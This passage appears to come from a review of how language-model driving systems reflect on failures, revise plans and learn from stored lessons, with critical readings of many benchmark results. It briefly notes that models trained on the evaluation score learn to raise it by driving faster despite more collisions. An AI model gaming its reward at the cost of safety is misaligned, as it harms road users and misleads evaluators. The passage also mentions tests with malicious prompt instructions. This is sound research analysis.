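Tao and colleagues therefore ran a further test on the mathematics task, in which the prompt stated whether the first answer was right but did not give the correct answer. All five models did better than with unaided revision. They kept at least 97 per cent of their correct answers but corrected fewer than half of the wrong ones. Choosing at random among the three other options would correct 33 per cent of them.

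| Model | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% |
| Claude-3.5 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 33% |
| Mistral-Large | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 17% |

This result suggests that a mistake may not be easy to repair just because a model has been told about it. PaLM 2 was told which step was wrong, while these models were told only that the final answer was wrong. The wrong answers also came from questions that were hard for the model, where it may have strongly favored a wrong option.

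### What newer reasoning models change

Reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering, are much better at locating mistakes. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) repeated Tyen and colleagues' test in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. Averaged over the five tasks, OpenAI's o3 located 84 per cent of mistakes correctly, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4 when it was given the whole chain in one prompt. GPT-4's best result, which Tyen and colleagues reported using a separate prompt for each step, was 53 per cent. Training in reasoning seems to be part of the cause, since the reasoning version of one Qwen model averaged 65 per cent and the ordinary version of the same size averaged 47.

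Von Recum and colleagues also interrupted nine reasoning models partway through a problem, inserted a wrong step, a false fact or irrelevant text, and let them continue. The models usually still reached the correct answer, though early interruptions and smaller model size made this less likely. Recovery often involved short expressions of doubt such as "wait" and could more than triple the length of the reasoning, which would be a serious drawback in a moving car. The researchers used only problems that every model had already solved, so the test does not show whether models can recover from errors they make because a problem is too hard.

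Revising a finished answer still does little to improve it. Tao and colleagues tested two newer models on the mathematics task, and revision lowered GPT-5.2's score from 84.2 to 83.1 per cent and GPT-5-mini's from 96.8 to 96.4. GPT-5.2 had plenty of room to improve, though GPT-5-mini had little. Reasoning models probably correct many of their mistakes before giving a first answer, leaving those they can't easily detect.

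A current model would therefore probably review crashes better than GPT-4, particularly when it has to pick the faulty decision out of a long record. The improvement may not fully carry over from Tyen and colleagues' test to driving, because the test's text contains everything needed to find the mistake, while a crash record may omit the cause, as when LeapAD's vision model overlooked a car.

### A real failure with the wrong diagnosis

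In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. After a failure, it had to choose the reason from a list of five error types and write a rule for the next attempt. The software enforced this format by blocking any output that would break it. A comparison version reflected on its failures in free text.

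The fixed format lowered accuracy from 50 to 38 per cent on 100 questions. Twenty-three answers went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The choice of questions may also have favoured free text, because Zhou included 55 of them on the grounds that the free-text version had eventually solved them.

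In 96 of 100 cases, the model's first diagnosis was that its answer was in the wrong format, and on 58 questions it repeated that diagnosis until its attempts ran out. Some of these diagnoses were right. For example, the scoring program rejected "Three" because the expected answer was "three centuries". But Zhou concludes that the focus on format often hid deeper mistakes.

In one printed example, a wrongly recorded failure led the model to write a false rule. The model was asked which band had more members, Lawson or American Music Club. In its second attempt, it correctly answered Lawson, but the software recorded a failure, apparently because it couldn't extract the answer from the reply. The model then looked for a mistake in its reasoning and wrote a rule that American Music Club "likely has more members". In its third attempt, it reread the text, disregarded the rule and answered Lawson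 again, and the software accepted the answer.

In the printed record, the answer hadn't changed and the lesson was wrong, so this case does not seem to be the success Zhou describes, in which the model finally found its deeper error. A system that judged lessons by what happened next would still have rated this one as useful.

The same thing could happen in driving when another driver causes the crash, because DiLu and LUNA-AD both push the reviewer to find a fault even if the decision was sound.

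### How much a crash tells the reviewer

Huang and colleagues' negative findings concern models that revise without new information. After a crash, the reviewer has outside feedback, because the simulator has reported a failure that the driving model did not foresee. Kamoi and colleagues found that self-correction works when such outside feedback is available. All five models in Tao and colleagues' study also did better when the prompt stated whether they were wrong. Huang and colleagues' findings therefore don't prove that reflection after failure can't work.

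A crash provides much poorer feedback than the kind that works well in the laboratory. When a program fails, the error message often gives the line where it failed, and the programmer can run a corrected version at once. A crash shows that a drive went wrong, but not which of up to 30 decisions caused it, or whether any of them did. The reviewer therefore has to find the mistake, which GPT-4 did poorly even in short written chains of reasoning.

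In Tao and colleagues' test, the models were also told which answers were correct, and part of the benefit came from leaving those answers unchanged. But an uneventful drive doesn't show that each decision in it was correct.

The laboratory tests also differ in whether anything checks the correction. In the version of Huang and colleagues' experiment that produced gains, software compared the revised answer with the correct one and allowed another attempt if it was still wrong. DiLu and RESPOND store a correction after a single review. Tao and colleagues' test is a better comparison for them, because its models were told once that they were wrong and then corrected 17 to 41 per cent of their mistakes.

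Those rates don't apply directly to driving, since a mathematics question had one right answer and a traffic scene may have several safe manoeuvres. In the crash printed in the DiLu paper, any of the four other actions would have avoided vehicle 408, although moving left might have caused a different collision. A random choice among those four would also have avoided the original crash, so avoiding it is weak evidence that the reviewer understood what went wrong. Researchers could measure the reviewer's contribution by rerunning scenes from the same moment with its corrections and with random replacements.

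The laboratory findings apply more directly to reflection before acting, when a model rechecks a plan and no crash has occurred. A model that has not been trained to revise its answers and receives no new information, such as the results of simulating the plan, is in the same position as the models Huang and colleagues tested.

### How closely agents follow their memories

A correct lesson helps only if the model follows it, but a model that follows its memory closely will also follow wrong lessons. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* using three agents, which are systems in which a language model carries out tasks. One answers questions about medical records, one detects attacks on computer networks, and the third, AgentDriver, plans driving paths.

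Unlike DiLu, AgentDriver outputs a path instead of a meta-action, and its test is open-loop, on 2,000 recorded scenes from nuScenes. A path counts as a success if its average distance from the human driver's path over three seconds is below 2.5 m. The prompt includes one stored case, the most similar to the current scene. The search compares the car's own state, goal and recent movement, but not the surrounding traffic, so a case from an empty road could match a scene with a stopped car ahead.

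Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this "experience following" and report the same pattern for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They show the pattern as curves but don't report how often the agent copied. For the driving agent, the curves are weak evidence, because the formula in the paper's appendix compares the new path with the human driver's path, not with the retrieved one. Similar scenes also require similar driving, so the outputs could be alike even if the model copied nothing.

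Changing the memory itself is a better test. When Xiong and colleagues added random errors to the stored paths and changed nothing else, AgentDriver's success rate fell rapidly within 500 scenes. The model was evidently using the stored paths and did not reliably reject the bad ones.

In the main experiment, AgentDriver began with 180 human-driven cases and could add its own paths as it went. The versions differed only in which of these paths they added.

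| What AgentDriver adds to memory | Final number of cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 180 | 40.5% |
| Every path | 2,125 | 32.5% |
| Paths that a language model approves | 1,161 | 37.0% |
| Paths within 2.5 m of the human driver's | 1,178 | 50.9% |

Adding every new case to the memory gave worse results than adding none, even though it made the memory almost twelve times as large. The two filters kept nearly the same number of cases, so the 14-point gap between them reflects the quality of the cases they kept. The language model approved 981 new paths in a run where only about 740 met the 2.5 m limit, so at least 240 of the approved paths, or about a quarter, did not meet it.

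The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language model, which judged whether a path headed for the goal, stayed on the road and avoided collisions. A path can do all that without resembling the human driver's. The stricter filter used the same limit as the final score and needed a recording of what a human did in the same scene, which a car on the road doesn't have. DiLu's filter checks only how a drive ended, so it needs less information but is probably less accurate.

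To measure how errors spread, Xiong and colleagues reran each version with the same retrieved cases but replaced the stored paths with those of human drivers, making an error-free version for comparison. When the agent stored every path or used the language model as a filter, the gap between the original and error-free versions widened during the test, because poor paths influenced later ones, which then entered the memory too. With the strict filter, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 scenes the agent performed slightly better than the error-free version.

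Deleting stored cases helped the driving agent less than filtering them at the start. With the strict filter, removing cases that had repeatedly led to poor paths raised the success rate from 50.9 to 51.8 per cent. Removing rarely used cases cut the memory from 1,178 cases to 467 without changing the success rate. With the language model as judge, deletion based on past results lowered the success rate from 37.0 to 34.0 per cent, presumably because the judge also removed good cases.

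### How a wrong lesson survives deletion

AgentDriver stores what it did, whereas reflection also produces conclusions about what to do next time. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared the two kinds of memory. Three language models worked through ten rounds of simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, and were then tested on new tasks. Averaged over nine combinations of model and task, agents succeeded 53.5 per cent of the time with a memory of raw records, 49.0 per cent with written rules and summaries, and 49.3 per cent with both.

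The title overstates the case against memory. Without memory, the same models averaged about 41 per cent success, and they did better with rule memory in all nine combinations. The best design, at 59.9 per cent, stored only the raw records, wrote advice for the current task when needed, and discarded it afterwards. Storing that advice lowered success in all four comparisons, from 54.7 to 26.7 per cent in the worst case and from 96.0 to 92.7 per cent in the mildest.

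Wang and colleagues suggest that wrong rules can reproduce themselves. A rule shapes what the agent does, and a model that later draws lessons from the record of those actions could write the same rule again, even if someone deleted the original. The needless braking in DiLu's flawed correction might recur in this way. Cleaning the memory would mean finding the records that the rule influenced as well as the rule itself.

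Their evidence for this cycle is only suggestive. They flagged a rule as bad if the success rate of tasks that used it was at least five percentage points lower than that of tasks that did not. In most of the six settings, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves. But agents may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, which would make those rules look bad. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say the results can't establish a causal effect.

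They tested the immediate effect of wrong rules more directly. On 30 everyday digital tasks in simulated apps, an agent succeeded in 23 per cent (about 7 tasks) without rules, 40 per cent (about 12) with correct rules and 20 per cent (about 6) with deliberately wrong ones. Correct rules helped noticeably, but the drop of about one task with wrong ones could easily be chance. A single wrong rule may therefore do limited harm at first, and the greater risk is that it stays in use for many rounds.

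The poor results from written rules seem to conflict with those from RESPOND, where partial patterns prevented far more repeat crashes than exact records did. The form of the rules may explain the difference. A RESPOND pattern specifies which cells of the grid must match before it applies, and software checks for the match. A written rule such as "leave more space before changing lanes" has no such conditions, so the model has to decide each time whether the advice fits the scene.

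## Models trained to revise a plan before acting

A lesson stored after a crash can help only on a later drive. Some newer systems check each plan before the car carries it out, which could stop the car from acting on a bad decision. The model then has to find the mistake without a collision report. Models not trained in revision are poor at this, but Kamoi and colleagues found that large-scale training in it can make self-correction work. Several groups have now given vision-language-action models such training.

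Training on corrected mistakes may improve a model's first plans, so better results don't necessarily show that revising a plan helps. To measure what revision contributes, researchers have to compare the trained model's results with revision on and off.

### One scene through IRR-Drive

Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Intend, Reflect, Refine*, present IRR-Drive, a model with 4 billion parameters in its main version. It receives camera images, the car's own state and its recent movement, and plans a path for the next four seconds. Suppose a van is parked partly in the car's lane. If IRR-Drive treats the scene as hard, it works in four steps:

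1. It writes a first intention, such as keeping speed and staying in the lane.
2. It predicts a bird's-eye view, a map of the scene from above, as it would look if the car followed that intention. The model writes this map as a series of codes from a fixed list of visual patterns, so it can produce the map in the same way as text.
3. It writes a critique based on the map, for example that the car would hit the van.
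4. It writes a revised intention, such as slowing down and passing on the left, and turns it into the final path.

In an easy scene, the model goes straight from its first intention to the path.

To make training examples, Chen and colleagues ran a simple planner on recorded scenes and labelled the 4,000 with the lowest scores as hard. For each, the NAVSIM simulator drew the future that the planner's path would lead to. Another model wrote the critique from the path, the map and the score, and the human driver's path served as the correction. The training critiques are therefore based on simulated outcomes, but on the road IRR-Drive has to predict the outcome itself.

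Reinforcement learning then taught the model when to reflect. Part of the reward depends on the path, and part on whether the model chose correctly between answering directly and reflecting. In an easy scene, only a direct answer earns the second part. In a hard scene, a direct answer earns it only if the path scores above 0.92 out of 1, and otherwise the model has to reflect.

### How much reflection added

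NAVSIM scores a scene by multiplying the results of its collision and road checks by a weighted average of progress (5/12), time to collision (5/12) and comfort (2/12). A revision that prevents a crash can therefore raise the score from 0 to nearly 100, while one that makes the car drive slightly further changes it little.

Chen and colleagues trained one version of IRR-Drive to reflect on every scene and another never to reflect. Constant reflection added 0.2 points, equivalent to turning one complete failure in 500 scenes into a perfect drive, and raised the average running time from 1.46 to 3.03 seconds. The version that chose when to reflect did so on 20.6 per cent of scenes, scored 91.3 and took 1.70 seconds on average.

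Although the gain was small, the version that always reflected drove more cautiously. It did better on time to collision (95.2 against 93.4) but made less progress (86.2 against 87.6). The two versions were trained separately, so some of this difference may not come from reflection at driving time.

The average of 1.70 seconds also understates the delay in hard scenes, where the model still needs about three seconds. In that time, a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 45 m, and three of the plan's four seconds have passed before the model finishes it. The score doesn't penalize this delay. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that IRR-Drive is not yet fully suitable for real-time use.

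Their test of different rewards raises further doubts about how useful the reflection was.

| Training | Score | Scenes with reflection | No collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 87.6 | 11.1% | 98.6 | 81.1 |
| Reward for the NAVSIM score | 88.9 | 1.9% | 98.0 | 84.1 |
| With a reward for choosing the right mode | 90.5 | 22.9% | 96.9 | 90.8 |
| With a further reward for ending near the human driver's position | 91.3 | 20.6% | 98.0 | 88.5 |

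When the reward depended on the NAVSIM score alone, reflection almost disappeared. If reflecting had reliably led to better paths, this reward should have encouraged it. The model may have reflected too rarely at the start to discover the benefit, or the benefit may have been small. Reflection became common again only when training rewarded it directly.

The final model was also no better at avoiding collisions than the model before reinforcement learning, and its time-to-collision result fell from 95.4 to 93.7. Its score was higher because it stayed on the road more often (98.3 against 95.6) and made more progress. The 7.4-point gain in progress alone added about 7.4 × 5 ÷ 12 = 3.1 points to the score.

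Chen and colleagues also tested the model without the written critique, the predicted map, or both. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 89.9 with neither. Adding either one raised the score by 0.6 or 0.7 points, and adding both raised it to 91.3. Before reinforcement learning, the critique and the map made almost no difference, with all four versions scoring between 87.2 and 87.6.

More reflection did not consistently improve results. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold for direct answers in hard scenes from 0.92 to 0.96, the model reflected on 34.8 per cent of scenes and its score fell to 90.1. At 0.90, it reflected on 14.9 per cent and scored 90.2. The best setting may lie in a narrow range, or scores may vary by about a point between training runs, in which case a difference of 0.2 points would mean nothing.

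### Switching revision off

*Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) separates training from revision most clearly. Its model first writes meta-actions with times, such as keeping speed for 0.9 seconds and then accelerating until 6.4 seconds. It then writes either "Action", followed directly by a path, or "Thinking", followed by a critique and a revised list of meta-actions.

The corrections come from human drivers. For each training scene, the model planned six paths from its own meta-actions and six from the human driver's. Peng and colleagues kept the scenes in which the model's meta-actions led to an error of more than half a metre and the human's led to a better path. A larger model was then shown both sets of meta-actions and explained why the first was worse, under instructions never to reveal that it had seen the human's choice. The driving model has to find the better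 choice without seeing the human's.

The main test is open-loop and compares six planned paths per scene with the path the human drove. The table gives the average distance in metres from the human's path, for the closest of the six and for all six.

| Version | Closest path | All six paths |
|---|---|---|
| No training in revision | 0.841 | 1.622 |
| Extra training on the selected scenes, without critiques | 0.791 | 1.504 |
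| Training in revision, revision switched off | 0.790 | 1.489 |
| Revision when the model chooses it | 0.765 | 1.561 |
| Revision every time | 0.932 | 2.114 |

About two thirds of the improvement in the closest path (0.051 of 0.076 m) remained with revision switched off. Extra training on the same scenes without critiques gave almost the same result, so learning to write critiques did little to improve the model's first plans. That improvement seems to have come from more practice on scenes where the model had chosen badly.

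Selective revision, which the model used in 14.8 per cent of its answers, brought the closest of its six paths 0.025 m nearer to the human's but increased the average error over all six by 0.072 m. Revision probably made the paths more varied, so that the best one improved while others got worse. A car has to choose a path without the human's to compare against, and if it chose at random, it would on average stay closer to the human's path with revision off.

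A second round of training cut the share of answers with revision to 8.3 per cent and the average error to 1.503 m, an error still slightly higher than that of the first-round model with revision off. Without revision training, 2.24 per cent of paths collided with other road users' recorded movements, and after the first round 1.91 per cent did. Peng and colleagues don't report collisions with revision off, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from the training and how much from revision itself.

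Peng and colleagues also measured how closely the meta-actions matched the human driver's. Revision raised the match from 91.5 to 92.1 per cent when the model could choose whether to revise, but lowered it from 91.3 to 85.7 per cent when the model had to revise every time. These are averages, and the researchers don't count how many individual plans improved or got worse.

The damage from constant revision probably comes from the training examples. They contain critiques of flawed plans, so a model that has to criticize a good plan is likely to report a flaw that isn't there. Another version was trained on critiques for all scenes, written by a model that could mark a plan as already good. This version revised 67 per cent of the time without any comparable loss of accuracy.

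Revision could greatly improve the plans if it were reliable. When Peng and colleagues supplied the human driver's meta-actions, the error of the closest path fell from 0.841 to 0.483 m. In one published example, revision changed a dangerous plan so that the car slowed down and waited for a crossing pedestrian.

In two other examples, revision made a reasonable plan worse. On a straight road, the model first planned to keep its speed and lane, then moved into the left lane because it looked less congested. At a junction, it first planned to wait about three seconds for another vehicle and then move off. Its critique was that this would mean ignoring a red light, so it revised the plan to wait the full 6.4 seconds. The human driver moved off after about 4.5 seconds, and Peng and colleagues conclude that the reason to wait was the vehicle in front, not the light.

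Peng and colleagues use the length of the model's output to measure how much extra work revision takes. Answers averaged 87 tokens (short pieces of text) without revision, 113 with selective revision and 257 with revision every time.

### A check inside every answer

In *AutoDrive-R²*, Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe the scene, calculate how the car is moving, apply traffic rules and then re-examine this reasoning before giving a path. One large model wrote worked examples for about 8,000 scenes, and a second checked them and rejected about a quarter. Yuan and colleagues trained the driving model on the remaining 6,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward smooth paths close to the human driver's.

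On recorded nuScenes scenes, the model's paths were on average 0.19 m from the human driver's over three seconds. When the training examples had no reflection step, the distance was 0.23 m. Removing that step changes both what the model learns and how it reasons while driving, so the comparison doesn't show which accounts for the 4 cm difference.

In one printed answer, the model first took a grassy bank for the end of the road and planned to stop. In the reflection step, it noticed that the lane line curved to the right and concluded that the road continued. The second judgement had a better basis because it used a detail in the image that the model had overlooked.

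### Keeping corrections in training

ELF-VLA uses corrections only in training and does no revision while driving. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures*, designed it for scenes where reinforcement learning gets stuck. The model tries each scene eight times, and the training compares the attempts using

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

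Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight attempts score 0, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the scene.

ELF-VLA therefore gives a larger model the failed path, the human driver's path and the detailed scores whenever an attempt scores below 0.8, and the larger model writes a report on what went wrong. The driving model tries again with this report, and ELF-VLA adds one retry to the original eight attempts if it scores higher than all of them. If the retry scores 0.9 and the others 0, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.28, counting only the driving score. The retry's advantage is then 0.8 ÷ 0.28, or about 2.8. Training makes that path more likely even when the model doesn't have the report.

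| Training | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 87.4 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 89.0 |
| With the human driver's path as an extra attempt | 89.2 |
| With retries after a standard message that the path was wrong | 89.6 |
| With retries after a detailed report | 91.0 |

The detailed report helped the model more than being told only that it had failed, which fits the laboratory finding that models often can't repair a mistake just because they have been told about it. During training, every attempt failed in 1.08 per cent of scenes, compared with 2.73 per cent under plain reinforcement learning. But the model's choice of manoeuvre improved less than its paths did. It matched the human driver's speed and lane decisions in 80.3 per cent of scenes, compared with 79.3 per cent after plain reinforcement learning.

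The choice of training scenes also mattered. Luo and colleagues selected 24,000 scenes that were difficult or gave inconsistent results. With the same number of randomly chosen scenes, the score was only 88.9.

The reports can be wrong. One printed report compares positions "at t=8 seconds", although the plan lasts four seconds and has eight points. It also lists insufficient progress as the error, but the plan ended 16.33 m ahead and the human's path 16.27 m ahead. The real difference was 1.79 m sideways. A flawed report does limited harm because the simulator scores the retry, and a retry that doesn't score higher than the original attempts has no effect on training. DiLu and RESPOND don't check their corrections this way.

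Since ELF-VLA doesn't revise while driving, it needs only 0.1 seconds to write its reasoning and path. IRR-Drive takes 1.46 seconds even without reflection, but the times aren't directly comparable because the two teams used different hardware.

In the second half of 2026, two more groups kept corrections in training. *RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the larger model's report with a diagnosis based on facts from the simulator, such as when the first collision happened and with what. The correction is a similar path from a collection of human drives, used only if it is safe when simulated in the current scene. RefineDrive scored 91.7, compared with 91.2 without correction training and 91.3 without the diagnosis. Correction training raised the no-collision result from 97.8 to 98.7 but lowered progress from 88.8 to 87.2, so safety improved more than the overall score did.

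Luo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect-VLA*, measured how much a model could gain from revising its plan with excellent feedback. The feedback comes from the NAVSIM evaluator, which has access to how the other traffic moved and what the human driver did. Software turns the evaluator's results into a written diagnosis and advice, and the model plans again. The researchers then trained the same model to produce the better plan on its first attempt, by moving the probability of each step in its path towards the probability the model gave that step when it had the advice.

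| Size of model | First plan | Revised with the evaluator's advice | Single plan after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 86.3 | 92.4 | 89.3 |
| 2 billion | 87.4 | 92.7 | 90.0 |
| 4 billion | 88.4 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The largest model gained 4.8 points from the advice and kept about two thirds of that gain after training, while the smaller models kept about half of theirs. Plain reinforcement learning brought the largest model almost as high, to 91.2, but took 33.4 hours per 10,000 examples instead of 2.4.

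The 4.8-point gain is far larger than the 0.2 points IRR-Drive gained from reflecting on every scene. The comparison is rough, because the advice in Reflect-VLA draws on the human driver's path and the IRR-Drive versions had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Still, it suggests that these models can use a good critique and that producing one without knowing the future is the harder problem. When the advice left out the comparison with the human's path, the largest Reflect-VLA model still scored 92.1 after revision, but the rest of the advice also came from an evaluator that knew how the traffic would move.

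*EvoAD* (2026) combines revision with a memory of past scenes and a learned model of how the current scene will develop. It plans in several rounds, each ending with feedback on the path it followed. These repeated attempts are possible in software, which can replay a recorded scene, but not on the road.

### Four seconds of replayed traffic

Luo and colleagues tested ELF-VLA only on NAVSIM's replayed traffic, a limitation they acknowledge. If a revised plan has the car edge forward so that an approaching van gives way, such a test can't show whether the plan would have worked. Tests that measure distance from a human's path count any departure from that path as an error. For example, the lane change on the straight road in *Counterfactual VLA* may have been safe, though unnecessary.

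These plans are also short, covering three seconds in AutoDrive-R², four in the NAVSIM tests and 6.4 in *Counterfactual VLA*. A car that brakes from 15 m/s at 3 m/s² needs five seconds to stop, so a four-second plan ends while it is still moving at 3 m/s. A revision that leaves the car in the wrong lane for a turn ten seconds later can get a high score. In each of these tests, the model also makes only one plan per scene. A real car has to plan repeatedly, and a model that revises its plan at one moment could return to the original the next.

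In a closed-loop test in Bench2Drive, Reflect-VLA succeeded on 59.09 per cent of routes, against 57.73 per cent for AutoVLA, an earlier model. The rates fit 130 and 127 successes on 220 routes, a difference of only three. The comparison is between two different systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections.

Several of these models also train directly on the NAVSIM score used to evaluate them, so they can learn to raise it by driving faster even if they crash slightly more often. When Sun and colleagues used the score as the reward, progress rose from 82.0 to 87.2 and the no-collision result fell from 98.7 to 98.2. By the formula, the extra progress adds about 2.2 points to the score, while the additional collisions subtract about half a point.

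A predicted future can also repeat the mistake it is supposed to reveal. IRR-Drive uses the same images and the same model for its first intention, its predicted map and its critique. If it overlooks a cyclist behind a parked van, the map will probably omit the cyclist too, and the critique will approve a path that hits the cyclist. A separate detector or another sensor could catch some of these errors, because it might see the cyclist. IRR-Drive has also learned to predict traffic that ignores the car's movements, because the maps in its training data came from NAVSIM, where nobody reacts to the car.

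## Trials in traffic and inputs the system was not prepared for

Most of the trials described so far took place in conditions close to those used to write the system's prompt, build its memory or train it. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), which presents a robustness benchmark, notes that most evaluations of language-based driving still use clean or narrowly controlled settings. Fewer experiments change the traffic, the prompt or the camera image. Performance usually falls in these experiments, and the reason it falls determines whether a lesson from a crash could help.

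### Denser traffic and an extra lane

Wen and colleagues filled DiLu's memory with 40 cases from a four-lane motorway at density 2.0, then tested it on five lanes at densities 2.5 and 3.0. They ran the same five-lane tests on GRAD, the reinforcement learning system, which had trained only on the four-lane road. Chen and colleagues later tested RESPOND in the same three settings.

| System | Four lanes, density 2.0 | Five lanes, density 2.5 | Five lanes, density 3.0 | Points lost overall | Share of successes lost |
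|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 69% | 47% | 10% | 59 | 86% |
| DiLu | 70% | 65% | 35% | 35 | 50% |
| RESPOND with exact matches only | 85% | 75% | 50% | 35 | 41% |
| RESPOND with exact matches and partial patterns | 100% | 80% | 70% | 30 | 30% |

The success rates of DiLu and the exact-match version of RESPOND both fell by 35 percentage points, which was a larger share of DiLu's successes. But exact-match RESPOND's failure rate grew by a larger factor, rising 3.3 times from 15 to 50 per cent, while DiLu's rose 2.2 times from 30 to 65 per cent. In the move to density 2.5, DiLu lost 5 points and the full version of RESPOND lost 20. Which system appears more robust therefore depends on the measure. The full version of RESPOND had the best results in all three settings, but at density 3.0 it still crashed in 30 per cent of its half-minute drives.

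DiLu's 35 per cent success rate can't come from ten single drives, but it would fit 7 successes in 20, perhaps from running each of the ten test scenarios twice. DiLu would then have fallen from 14 successes to 7, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. If RESPOND also had 20 drives, it fell from 20 successes to 14, and the corresponding figure is about 2 per cent. Two drives through the same scenario are likely to have similar results, so the real uncertainty is greater.

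The losses don't show how poorly the old memories suited the new road, because denser traffic is harder for any driver and the test also changed the number of lanes. A fair comparison would require filling a second memory on the five-lane road and testing both memories there. If DiLu succeeded in 35 per cent of drives with either memory, the old memories would have been as useful on that road as the new ones. Neither team reports this comparison.

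Wen and colleagues also varied the number of examples in the prompt, using a memory of 20 cases. With three examples, the median drive fell from 13 steps on the four-lane road to 5 on five lanes at density 3.0. With five examples, it fell from 30 steps to 23. They conclude that DiLu generalizes better with more examples. Five examples did produce much longer drives in the harder traffic, but the drop was almost the same, at seven steps compared with eight for three examples. Drives end at 30 steps, which may hide part of the drop with five examples.

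More examples raise the chance that at least one fits. Five examples are also a quarter of a memory of 20 cases, so the search doesn't have to be very accurate.

Another test compared a memory of 20 simulator cases with one of 20 cases from CitySim, a collection of real vehicle movements. The CitySim memory did better than no memory and held up better than the simulator memory in the denser traffic, possibly because real traffic contains more varied situations. But one memory from each source is too few to show that real traffic provides better lessons, because memories from the same source can differ greatly in how much they help. When Jia and Li built ten memories from a single simulator, only one did better than no memory.

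### Harder scenes and cars that react

LUNA-AD's success rate with replayed traffic fell from 96.93 per cent in random scenarios to 89.71 per cent in difficult ones, a drop of 7.22 points. Among the other systems that Yao and colleagues compared, Diffusion-Planner lost 11.15 points and Diffusion-ES lost 9.32. CALMM-Drive, an earlier system that used GPT-4o, lost only 6.05.

The success rate of the recorded human drives also fell in the difficult scenarios, from 96.93 to 91.18 per cent. They failed in 24 of the 272 scenarios, compared with 28 for LUNA-AD. Some of LUNA-AD's failures probably result from the simulation or its scoring rules. The test also changes conditions only to a limited extent, because LUNA-AD's memory and both sets of scenarios come from nuPlan.

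When the other cars reacted instead of replaying their recorded movements, LUNA-AD gained two successes in the difficult scenarios and lost one in the random ones. In the difficult scenarios, PLUTO, which combines rules with learning, lost 11 of its 240 successes, and PlanTF, a learned planner, lost 32 of its 215. Yao and colleagues attribute LUNA-AD's stability to its use of probabilities for several manoeuvres.

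However, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed rose from 214 successes to 233 with the same switch from replayed to reactive traffic. Reactive traffic is sometimes easier because its cars can brake for the test vehicle, whereas replayed cars may drive into it. LUNA-AD's total may therefore have stayed steady because some scenes became easier while others became harder.

### The same prompt on other roads and with other models

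Anvar and colleagues tested two models with the same prompt on three simulated roads, running 100 drives for each combination of model and road. The second road is a version of the motorway that takes less computing to simulate.

| Road | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 87% | 91% |
| Motorway, reduced version | 72% | 94% |
| Motorway with a merge | 31% | 75% |

The two models performed about equally well on the motorway, but at the merge Gemma succeeded more than twice as often as Qwen. A test on the original road would not have predicted this difference.

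The merge was harder, possibly because the prompt gives times to collision for three lanes but doesn't mention a ramp or a vehicle about to join from one. The model can't react to the vehicle until it affects one of those three values, which may be late.

The reinforcement learning agent in this study had trained only on the reduced motorway. It succeeded in 89 per cent of drives on the full motorway and 73 per cent at the merge, a drop of 16 points. Gemma's success rate also fell by 16 points, and Qwen's fell by 56. These results weaken the general conclusion Wen and colleagues draw from GRAD's collapse, that reinforcement learning overfits to its training road while a language model's knowledge transfers.

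*General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, 2026) reports a larger difference between models. The study simulated two cars approaching a point where their lanes join, with neither having priority. Separate copies of the same model controlled the two cars' acceleration but not their steering. With identical prompts, OpenAI's o3 had no collisions in 110 trials, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 28. Pairs of human drivers in the original experiment collided in 2.83 per cent of trials.

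### Reworded and damaged prompts

Mohammad and colleagues then removed one part of the prompt at a time. The table gives the share of trials that ended in a collision for five of the seven removals.

| Part removed | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 25.5% |
| Recent speeds and accelerations | 2.7% | 38.2% |
| The model's previous plan | 2.7% | 16.4% |
| Instruction to avoid collisions | 3.6% | 30.9% |
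| Instruction to drive like a human | 1.8% | 14.5% |
| Explicit choice between going first and yielding | 0.9% | 38.2% |

When the previous plan or the instruction to drive like a human was removed from the prompt, Gemini crashed less often and o3 slightly more often. Mohammad and colleagues conclude that prompt design doesn't carry over between models. The evidence for opposite effects is weak, because o3 had no collisions with the full prompt, so its collision rate could not fall. The number of trials is also unclear, because they report 55 per shortened prompt, but a rate of 0.9 per cent would require about 110. With 55 trials, chance could explain each of Gemini's changes from the full prompt.

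These experiments remove text instead of rewording it, and none of them changes the order of the options. A new order could cause errors in a system with a memory. DiLu's stored replies end in an action number, and 4 means decelerate. If a new order made 4 mean accelerate, old cases would pair sound reasoning for braking with the number for accelerating. A model that copied the number would then do the opposite of what the case recommends. Storing the action's name instead of its number would prevent this.

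In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested how models that plan a path from nuScenes recordings handle damaged prompts and sensor data. The prompt damage included wrong characters, missing words, irrelevant conversation in the car, a driver's command and a malicious instruction. The damage to camera and laser data included simulated fog and rain. Models that use language withstood most kinds of sensor damage better than planners that don't, but damaged prompts remained a significant weakness. The test is open-loop, so a collision means the planned path overlapped with recorded traffic.

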